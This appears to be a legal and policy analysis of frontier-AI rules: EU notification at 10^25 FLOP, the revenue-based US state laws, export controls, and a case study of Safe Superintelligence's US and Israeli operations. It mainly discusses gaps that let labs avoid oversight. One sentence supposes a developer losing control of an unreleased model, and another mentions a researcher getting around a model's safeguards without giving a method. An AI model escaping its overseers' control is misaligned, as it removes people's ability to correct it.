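Suppose a lab approves this run on 1 March, intends to sell the model in the EU, and starts training on 1 April with 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The notification is due by 15 March, before training begins, because the lab knew the size of the run when it approved the plan. The chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run passes 10^25 operations after about 14.5 days, in mid-April, and finishes around 23 May. If the deadline ran only from the day the model crossed the threshold, the lab would have until 29 April.

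The lab could argue that plans change and that it knew nothing for certain on 1 March. That argument may excuse a rough proposal with no budget. It would be weak once the lab had reserved the chips and prepared the data, and it would fail once training was under way with no plan to stop early.

The notification includes the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes. An annex to the Commission's guidelines gives two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. A lab that owns its chips can use either without help from a cloud company.

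In the same notification, the lab may argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the stricter rules. If the Commission agrees, those rules stop applying when it informs the lab. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a lab can't delay them with a hopeless argument.

The Commission can also request technical documentation on the training process, computing resources and energy use, and can roughly check the reported compute against the reported energy. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s takes about 9 gigawatt-hours at the power use per chip calculated earlier for Colossus. If a lab reported 90 gigawatt-hours for a run of that size, the Commission would have good reason to ask what the rest of the energy was used for. No American state can request such figures under its act, at least until New York's regulator writes further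 rules.

### How the exclusion for research works

These duties fall on providers, which the AI Act defines as those who develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market under their own name. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites a second exclusion, in Article 2(8), and concludes that the act covers only models on the EU market.

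This appears to contradict the early start of the notification period. A model still in training is in development, so it is not yet a general-purpose model under the act and the lab is not yet its provider, but the lab may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

The Commission appears to require notification during development only if the lab intends to sell the model in the EU. Its FAQ applies the duty to systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", and according to PPC Land, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run. This reading gives both clauses some effect. If the duty began only at release, the provision for a threshold that "will be met" would serve no purpose. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could give more weight to the exclusion.

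Intentions are also hard to prove. A lab could put off any decision about Europe until training was over, then notify the Commission shortly before launch. If the lab had sold its last five models in the EU, the Commission could reasonably infer that it meant to sell the sixth, but a new lab has no such record.

If the lab never releases the model, the exclusion probably covers it permanently. The one exception is that the Commission, in its FAQ, counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens job applicants in Paris might therefore count as placed on the market, but one that the lab's researchers in California use only to design the next model probably would not.

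The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk, even below 10^25 FLOP, based on the model's capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But the power applies only to general-purpose models as the act defines them, so the research exclusion limits it too.

### Three labs under the four laws

The table compares three labs and assumes all the provisions are in effect, as they will be in 2028. Each lab trains with more than 10^26 operations on chips it owns.

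- **The Tennessee lab** earns $5 billion a year and sells throughout the United States but has held its models back from the EU.
- **The Quebec lab** is a Canadian company that earns $2 billion a year. It sells in California and the EU and has no customers, staff or machines in New York or Illinois.
- **The unreleased lab** has its office in California and its cluster in Texas. It has no revenue, no affiliate with revenue and no released model.

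| Duty | Tennessee lab | Quebec lab | Unreleased lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, in California | No, because it has no revenue |
| Publish a report at release | Yes | Yes, in California | No, because it releases nothing |
| Send summaries on internal use | Yes | Yes, to California | No, because it has no revenue |
| Report safety incidents | Yes | Yes, to California and the EU | Yes, to California, but with no fine for silence |
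| File a state disclosure statement | Yes, in New York and Illinois | No, because it does nothing in either state | No, because it has no revenue |
| Hire an independent auditor | Yes, under Illinois law | Unclear | No, because it has no revenue |
| Notify the EU at 10^25 FLOP | No, because it doesn't sell there | Yes | No, because it releases nothing |
| Report a planned run to a US authority | No such duty | No such duty | No such duty |

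The state laws cover the Tennessee lab well, even though it owns its site. The same is true of SpaceX in Memphis and OpenAI on its future campus in Ohio. But the lab can avoid giving advance notice of a training run. With 100,000 H100s, it could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations between two quarterly summaries. The states would learn how the lab assessed the risks of using the model internally, and the public would hear about the model at release. The EU's notification would have brought in a regulator earlier, but the lab postpones it by holding the model back from Europe.

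Training abroad gains the Quebec lab little. SB 53 does not limit its coverage by where the developer is or where it trains. The lab could still argue that California has no authority over what happens in a Canadian data center. That argument is unconvincing for the release report, which concerns a product on sale to Californians, but stronger for the internal use of an unreleased model in Quebec. Whether the lab must have the audit required by the Illinois act is doubtful for a similar reason. Read literally, the act covers every large frontier developer anywhere, but a court would probably want some connection with Illinois.

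The lab also can't easily avoid the duties by letting another company sell the model. Supplying the model to an American distributor counts as deployment under SB 53, because it makes the model available to a third party. If a European company commissions the model and sells it under its own name, that company becomes the provider under EU law and has to notify the Commission. The remaining problem in both places is evidence, because the logs and most of the witnesses are in Canada. A state Attorney General would need Canadian help to get them. The Commission has a simpler form of pressure, because the lab needs an authorised representative in the EU before it can sell there.

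None of the main duties applies to a lab that releases nothing. The framework, the internal-use summaries, the disclosure statements and the audit depend on revenue, while the release report and the EU notification depend on release. The lab must still report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect its employees' right to report dangers. But SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for large developers, and so does Illinois for the same violations. If the lab hid an incident, SB 53 would provide no fine. An employee who lost her job for reporting the incident could sue, and such a suit may be the only way SB 53 could cost the lab money.

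The exemption would continue after the lab began selling, because the states use revenue from the preceding calendar year. If the lab launched a model in February 2028 and earned $3 billion by December, it would not become a large developer until January 2029. At launch, it would have to publish the model's languages and intended uses but none of its risk assessments.

California's legislature explained the revenue test as a way to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That reason fits a start-up that adapts someone else's model better than it fits a company that can pay for 10^26 operations, which is neither small nor behind the frontier in any ordinary sense. A test based on spending, like the $100 million condition in the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered a lab that had not released a model. The legislators wrote that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in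 future and that the state may then need further legislation. They can act on this through the annual review, in which the Department of Technology must consider whether the definition of a large developer covers "well-resourced" ones.

Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and its developer can use it for cyberattacks or lose control of it. The better argument for waiting until release is that most ways for a model to hurt the public require the public to have access to it. A regulator would also have to guard the details of a secret project. But the states already accept that unreleased models pose risks, since they require large developers to provide summaries on internal use. They have no safety-based reason to drop that requirement when a lab has no sales.

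### The voluntary federal arrangements of 2026

The federal government has no equivalent of these laws. The June 2026 executive order makes early government access voluntary, so the Tennessee lab could take part before each launch or decline. If it took part, officials would see the model itself, which no state regulator does.

A review before release never starts for a lab that doesn't release its model. The lab could still offer its model to the government, but it would have little reason to, since it has no product to delay or customers to reassure, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

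On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they could in principle apply between releases as well as before them.

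The accord is voluntary, and courts can't enforce it. It also doesn't replace the state laws. Federal law can preempt SB 53, but the accord is a promise between a president and six companies, not a federal law. All six signatories sell products, and Illinois law would require at least the large model developers among them to have an auditor from 2028 anyway. A lab that has no revenue and has released nothing would gain an auditor only if it signed, and it could dismiss the auditor without breaking any law.

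## Safe Superintelligence, a lab split between the US and Israel

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a lab with no revenue and no released model. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Tel Aviv. In July 2026, SSI announced a deal with Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold. Neither company has announced who will own the new machines or where they will be located, so any analysis of the duties that would apply to training on them has to cover several possible arrangements.

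### What SSI has disclosed

The Tel Aviv office does core research. Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* (2025) reported that SSI had recruited computer scientists and mathematicians there to build its first AI model and was looking for many dozens more in complete secrecy. Employees did not list the job on LinkedIn, and many worked from home. SSI seems to have grown more slowly than those hiring plans suggest. It had around 20 employees worldwide in spring 2025, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*, and still a few dozen in July 2026, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*.

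In April 2025, Google's cloud division agreed to give SSI access to its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs. Unnamed sources told CTech that SSI was the largest outside customer for these chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that SSI relied mainly on TPUs until the Nvidia deal.

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the lab access to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest computing platform. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. Reuters put the investment at $5 billion.

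The companies did not disclose the number of chips or how much compute SSI had before, so outsiders cannot convert "tenfold" into FLOP. "Access" could mean a purchase, a lease or a cloud rental. Sutskever spoke of "having access to a big NVIDIA computer", while Levy wrote of a small team that "operates a big computer". Levy's wording suggests that SSI will run the machines itself, but it may be only a figure of speech. It is also unclear whether SSI will keep using Google's chips. No later report appears to have answered these questions by early December 2026.

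### The compute and revenue tests

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. SSI has not published the number of operations used in any of its training runs. Ten times the compute will allow a run ten times as large if SSI trains for the same length of time and keeps its chips equally busy. That run would pass 10^26 operations if SSI's largest earlier run used more than 10^25.

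SSI could afford such a run. At $1.44 per H100-hour, the price used earlier for SB 1047, 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million, or 2% of Nvidia's reported investment. But Sutskever said in 2025 that "the age of scaling is ending", and SSI has been looking for a new way to make machines learn. If SSI found a method that needed much less compute, it could build a very capable model below the threshold, and the three state laws would not cover that model. SSI's statement in July that its research was now "worth scaling" makes a large run more likely, though it doesn't show that SSI has planned one above 10^26.

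The revenue test is easier to apply. Most state duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, and SSI has no revenue. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI or shared a controlling owner with it. At SSI's last reported valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion would buy about 16% of the company, and less if the valuation has risen.

SSI therefore closely resembles the lab with no released model in the comparison of state and EU laws. If it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, its main duty under state law will be to report critical safety incidents to California, but it will not be fined for failing to report them.

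SSI might have to issue a release report before its first product, because California counts giving a model to even one outside company as deployment. Nvidia said it had "rare access" to SSI's research before investing. If Nvidia's staff used a model above the threshold, SSI could argue that they were evaluating it, which California exempts. That argument seems good if Nvidia was checking the model as an investor, but weaker if Nvidia later uses the model in its own work.

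Under EU law, SSI would have to notify the Commission about a model above 10^25 FLOP if it intended to sell that model in the EU. SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so it could present every earlier model as research. Sutskever has also pledged not to launch a model before it meets the necessary safety standards, according to Globes. To require notification, the Commission would need evidence that SSI meant a particular training run for a European product.

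These results are the same wherever SSI trains, because the tests depend on the developer and the model. Export law and access to usage records depend much more on the arrangement, as the table shows. It describes the law in December 2026 and assumes Commerce has sent SSI no special instructions.

| Arrangement | US export licence | Federal duty to report training | Outside company with usage records | Israeli duties |
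|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud, used from Palo Alto | None for the computing | None | Cloud provider | None |
| The same cloud, used from Tel Aviv | None for the computing; possibly for technology sent to Israel | None | Cloud provider | Export controls on sensitive technology leaving Israel |
| SSI's own chips in the US | None for the chips; possibly for technology sent to Israel | None | None | The same, if the Tel Aviv team takes part |
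| Chips in Israel | Probably none for the chips; possibly for technology sent with them | None | Israeli provider, if SSI rents | The same, plus ordinary rules on buildings and power |

### Using an American cloud from either office

SSI is well suited to oversight through cloud providers when its Palo Alto researchers train on Google's TPUs. Google owns the chips, knows their speed and bills SSI for using them, so it could estimate the FLOP in a run. But no federal rule requires Google to report that estimate. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would not have required this either, because SSI's Palo Alto company is American. Its founders would have counted as US persons while they lived in California, whatever their citizenship.

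Google is also less independent than a cloud provider should ideally be, because its parent company, Alphabet, owns shares in SSI and Google trains competing models. Like SpaceX with Anthropic, it would be collecting usage data on a rival.

If the Tel Aviv team logs in to the same machines, the chips stay in the United States. As with the Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, the rental is not an export and the November 2026 rule doesn't apply. SSI therefore needs no export licence to give the team this access, though it may need one for files the team downloads.

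Under the customer-identification proposal, if an Israeli subsidiary of SSI had its own cloud account, Google would have had to verify it as a foreign customer and report a qualifying training run. If the Palo Alto company held the account, the same engineers could have done the same work without a report. Press coverage describes a Tel Aviv office and research team but doesn't identify the company that employs the researchers.

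The Remote Access Security Act could affect the Tel Aviv team if Congress passes it. Under the House version, BIS could require a licence for Israeli engineers to use American chips over a network if the Commerce Secretary found a serious risk. The Senate version would cover them only if they worked for a company with a parent in China or another listed country.

### Buying chips for an American site

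If SSI buys Nvidia machines and runs them in the United States, no cloud provider will have records of how it uses them. The Jerusalem Post reports that a recent data center project in Modi'in, Israel, has 4,000 Nvidia processors that cost about $300 million, or $75,000 each. At that price, SSI could buy roughly 67,000 processors with $5 billion.

Suppose these are B200s, the Nvidia chips in Israel's national supercomputer. Going by the chip counts in the November 2026 rule, a B200 is about 2.27 times as fast as an H100, or roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would perform:

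67,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^19 operations per second

It would reach 10^26 in about 19 days. Vera Rubin chips will be faster and probably cost more, and SSI may spend much of the money on staff, buildings or rented machines. Still, the estimate shows that SSI could plausibly own a cluster large enough for a frontier training run.

The cluster's theoretical maximum would be about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second. Under BIS's September 2024 proposal, SSI would have had to report both the cluster and any planned training run above 10^26 operations. BIS never put the proposal into effect, so SSI could build the cluster and train on it without telling a federal agency about the run.

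Local agencies and electricity companies would know about the site. The Modi'in data center uses 8 megawatts for 4,000 processors, or 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 67,000 processors would need about 134 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite. But SSI is private and doesn't publish accounts like SpaceX's. If it leased an unmarked building through another company, an analyst might find the cluster without learning who was using it.

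Nvidia would be the best outside source on the number of chips, but it has a financial interest in SSI's success and probably a duty to keep SSI's research confidential. If Nvidia or another company kept ownership of the chips and rented them to SSI, it would be a compute provider with records similar to Google's.

### Whether chips need a licence for Israel

Israel is not among the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out for chip licences, nor is it affected by the rule's separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. But Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restored an older requirement for countries in the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) estimates that about 40 countries already needed licences.

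Israel is in group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. It is also in A:6, whose members qualify for some easier treatment. BIS's older requirement, written in October 2023, exempted countries in A:5 or A:6 even if they were also in a D group. A shipment to Israel therefore probably needs no licence today, provided the restored requirement keeps that exemption. An exporter would have to confirm this in the current regulations and would still need a licence for a prohibited buyer or use.

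Israel doesn't have the status of the closest US allies in other parts of the chip rules. Holland & Knight notes that it is outside country groups A:1 and A:5, so Israeli companies that design advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized" designers. Their manufacturers may need a licence to deliver the finished chips unless BIS has approved the designer separately. This affects Israeli chip companies rather than a lab that buys chips from Nvidia.

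The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited imports directly. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists the countries that BIS favoured for exports of model weights, and Israel is not among them. Israel was not under an arms embargo either, so it fell into the middle tier, where imports would have been capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, or 22,000 B200s, through 2027. The two data centers and the first phase of a third that The Jerusalem Post describes would together hold 26,000 processors. If all of these were B200s, Israeli operators could have reached the cap, but BIS never enforced it.

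Commerce could still tighten the rules for Israel. BIS named five countries and left the Commerce Secretary the power to add more after consulting other officials. If Israel were added, SSI could probably use the exemption for companies with an American headquarters, and BIS would receive monthly reports about the chips, though these would not have to include what SSI trained on them.

### Whether Israel has room for a large training run

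Israel's national supercomputer is too small for a frontier training run. The Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that supports Israeli technology companies, described the programme in *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026). The programme will allocate a total of 1,000 B200 chips over the coming years, 70% to companies and the rest to researchers. Companies apply for at least 16 chips for one to six months.

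If SSI got the entire 70% for six months, it could perform about 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. That would meet the EU's threshold but is only a tenth of the American one. But the agency would have to share the chips among many companies, and to apply, SSI would have to tell the Israeli government something about its work.

Private data centers have more capacity. The table assumes that each site uses B200s at 40% utilisation and that one customer has all of the site's chips.

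| Site | Processors | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer, inside the Modi'in data center | 1,000 | About 3.5 years |
| Modi'in at its opening | 4,000 | About 320 days |
| Modi'in after a possible expansion | 8,000 | About 160 days |
| Beit Shemesh, planned first phase | 20,000 | About 64 days |
| Beit Shemesh at its maximum, by 2035 | About 110,000 | About 12 days |

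The planned site at Beit Shemesh, west of Jerusalem, is the first that could complete such a run in a few months. Its first phase may be smaller than the table suggests. The Jerusalem Post reports that this phase will have 20,000 processors and about 20 megawatts, which is only 1 kilowatt per processor. At 2 kilowatts per processor, the rate at Modi'in, 20 megawatts would support 10,000 processors, and the run would take about 129 days. The figure of 110,000 processors assumes the same rate and the full 220 megawatts that the developer hopes to install within a decade.

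Electricity may hold these projects back. Israeli data center planners complain that the government has no energy plan for them, and Orit Farkash-Cohen, who chairs the parliament's AI committee, has criticised the lack of a target for computing power. The national supercomputer takes up a quarter of the Modi'in data center, so SSI would need about 14 months to reach 10^26 operations using the rest.

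SSI could use machines in Israel for experiments and for training medium-sized models. But its tenfold expansion is due by July 2027, and a cluster of the size estimated above would need more than six times the power planned for Beit Shemesh's first phase. Unless SSI's existing compute is very small, most of the new machines will almost certainly be outside Israel.

### What Israeli law asks of a developer

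Israeli law can affect SSI even if all its chips are in the United States, because its researchers in Tel Aviv produce code and technical knowledge. The Israeli Ministry of Defense licenses exports of defense technology under a 2007 law. The Ministry of Economy controls exports of many other dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

Israel's dual-use controls largely follow the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that Israel has not joined. These lists have covered items such as encryption and some tools for breaking into computers, but not the weights of general-purpose AI models. A researcher who sends training code or weights from Tel Aviv to Palo Alto therefore probably needs no Israeli licence. One might be needed if the team built a model for a military customer or specifically to exploit software vulnerabilities.

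In December 2023, the Israeli government adopted an AI policy that favours sector-specific rules and voluntary standards over a single general law. Israel does not appear to have enacted a compute threshold or a duty to report training runs. SSI still has to follow ordinary laws on privacy, employment and security, but the government seems unlikely to learn how large a model is through any of them.

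If SSI rented a whole Israeli data center, the provider would have usage records but no known duty to report the training to Israel. Under the November 2026 rule, the provider's chip suppliers would want evidence of who its customers are. They would be checking for companies with owners in China or other restricted countries, so an American lab that proved its ownership would satisfy them.

### Moving weights and knowledge between the offices

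Emailing model weights from Palo Alto to Tel Aviv sends them out of the United States, so it can be an export even though both offices belong to SSI. Showing controlled technology to an Israeli citizen who works in Palo Alto on a visa can be a deemed export. If the Tel Aviv office shares American technology with a colleague from a third country, that can be a deemed reexport.

None of these transfers automatically needs a licence. The EAR cover much ordinary American technology that companies can send to Israel without one. A company needs a licence if the technology is on a control list for that destination, if the recipient or use is prohibited, or if BIS tells the company to get one.

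The Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more would have been a bigger obstacle. Because Israel was not on the favoured list, BIS would normally have refused a licence to send weights there, though the exemption for companies based in allied countries might have helped SSI. SSI could not have avoided the control by having its Tel Aviv team do all the training in Israel on Nvidia chips. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that the control covered even models that foreign staff trained entirely abroad.

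BIS's export control on model weights exempted published weights and unpublished models trained with less compute than the most powerful published ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. SSI has published neither its models nor its research. However, the control is now gone, and the export list has no separate entry for model weights.

Technology for making advanced chips remains under export control, and the Nvidia deal may bring some of it into SSI's offices. Nvidia said the two companies would work together on its current and future computing platforms. If Nvidia shared unpublished chip designs with SSI's Palo Alto office, SSI would have to check the export rules before sending them to its Tel Aviv office or showing them to a foreign colleague in California. The rules would be less of a concern if SSI only told Nvidia which features its models needed.

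### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

Commerce has shown that it can restrict a particular model without publishing a rule. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter explicitly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

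Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The restrictions also covered its own foreign employees in the United States. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

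The letter cited two legal grounds. The 2018 export statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate rule lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown examines both grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

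Mayer Brown doubts that these grounds support the whole order:

- Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.
- Commerce treated use of a model over a network as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice on cloud software.
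- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Commerce used it to restrict access for foreigners everywhere.

Commerce's security concern had some factual basis, because the models reportedly could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. That helps justify a control on military intelligence services, but not necessarily one on every foreign engineer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce then lifted the restrictions, so the court may never rule on them.

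The uncertainty matters for SSI because its offices could share a model in different ways. If SSI copies the weights to a computer in Tel Aviv, a copy of the model has clearly left the United States. If the weights stay on an American server and Israeli researchers send questions to the model, only the questions and answers cross the border. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export in that case is the weights, the model's calculations or the capability itself. According to IAPS, the letter counted moving the model abroad "in any manner" as an export, but that wording doesn't clearly answer the question.

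Commerce would therefore have a stronger case against copying weights to Tel Aviv than against using them from there. It would still need a reason to restrict transfers to Israel. To use the military intelligence rule, it would have to argue that the model might be diverted from SSI's office to a country such as China. The power over emerging technologies could fit better, especially if BIS first published technical criteria for the models it considered dangerous. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could do this through an existing temporary category on the export list.

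A letter like Anthropic's would affect SSI differently. SSI has no public users to sort by nationality, and it could easily check the status of a few dozen employees. It could keep training with American citizens and permanent residents while it applied for a licence. But it might have to lock the Tel Aviv team out of the model, and if those researchers had built essential parts of it, the work could slow or stop.

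### What officials could inspect or stop

The US government has broad authority over SSI's Palo Alto company. With a valid legal order, it can demand records and question staff there. It can also ask Nvidia for sales records, as the Commerce Department did in the Megaspeed investigation, or get usage records from Google through a warrant or similar process. Officials could get much of the information needed to estimate a training run without the Tel Aviv office's cooperation.

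No current rule gives them a routine reason to do this. BIS never implemented its plan for quarterly reports, and California's Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation but has no power under SB 53 to inspect regularly.

Inspecting machines in Israel would be harder. An American court may order SSI to hand over records it controls in Tel Aviv, but American inspectors can't search an office or data center there without Israel's consent. Israeli authorities could enter under their own laws, but they would need a legal reason, and Israel doesn't appear to have a rule on AI training that provides one. The same limits apply to Israeli authorities if the Tel Aviv team trains on chips in California.

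Suppliers can sometimes act faster than officials. Google could cut off SSI's rented TPUs if the contract or a government order allowed it. Nvidia could refuse further deliveries but could not easily recall chips that SSI already owned. To stop a training run on those chips, the government would have to obtain an order against SSI or restrict the people and technology involved.

Officials would also have to know about the model. In Anthropic's case, according to Reddie, an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration. Fable 5 was already on the market, so outsiders could test it. SSI has no customers who could make a similar discovery. Nvidia has seen some of SSI's research as an investor, but it has no known duty to report what it saw.

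The other likely source is an employee. If SSI has become a frontier developer, California protects its safety staff in Palo Alto when they report a serious danger. A researcher in Tel Aviv would be less certain of protection, because a court might not apply those protections to a job in Israel. Secret hiring and work from home also make it harder for investigators to learn who was on the team.
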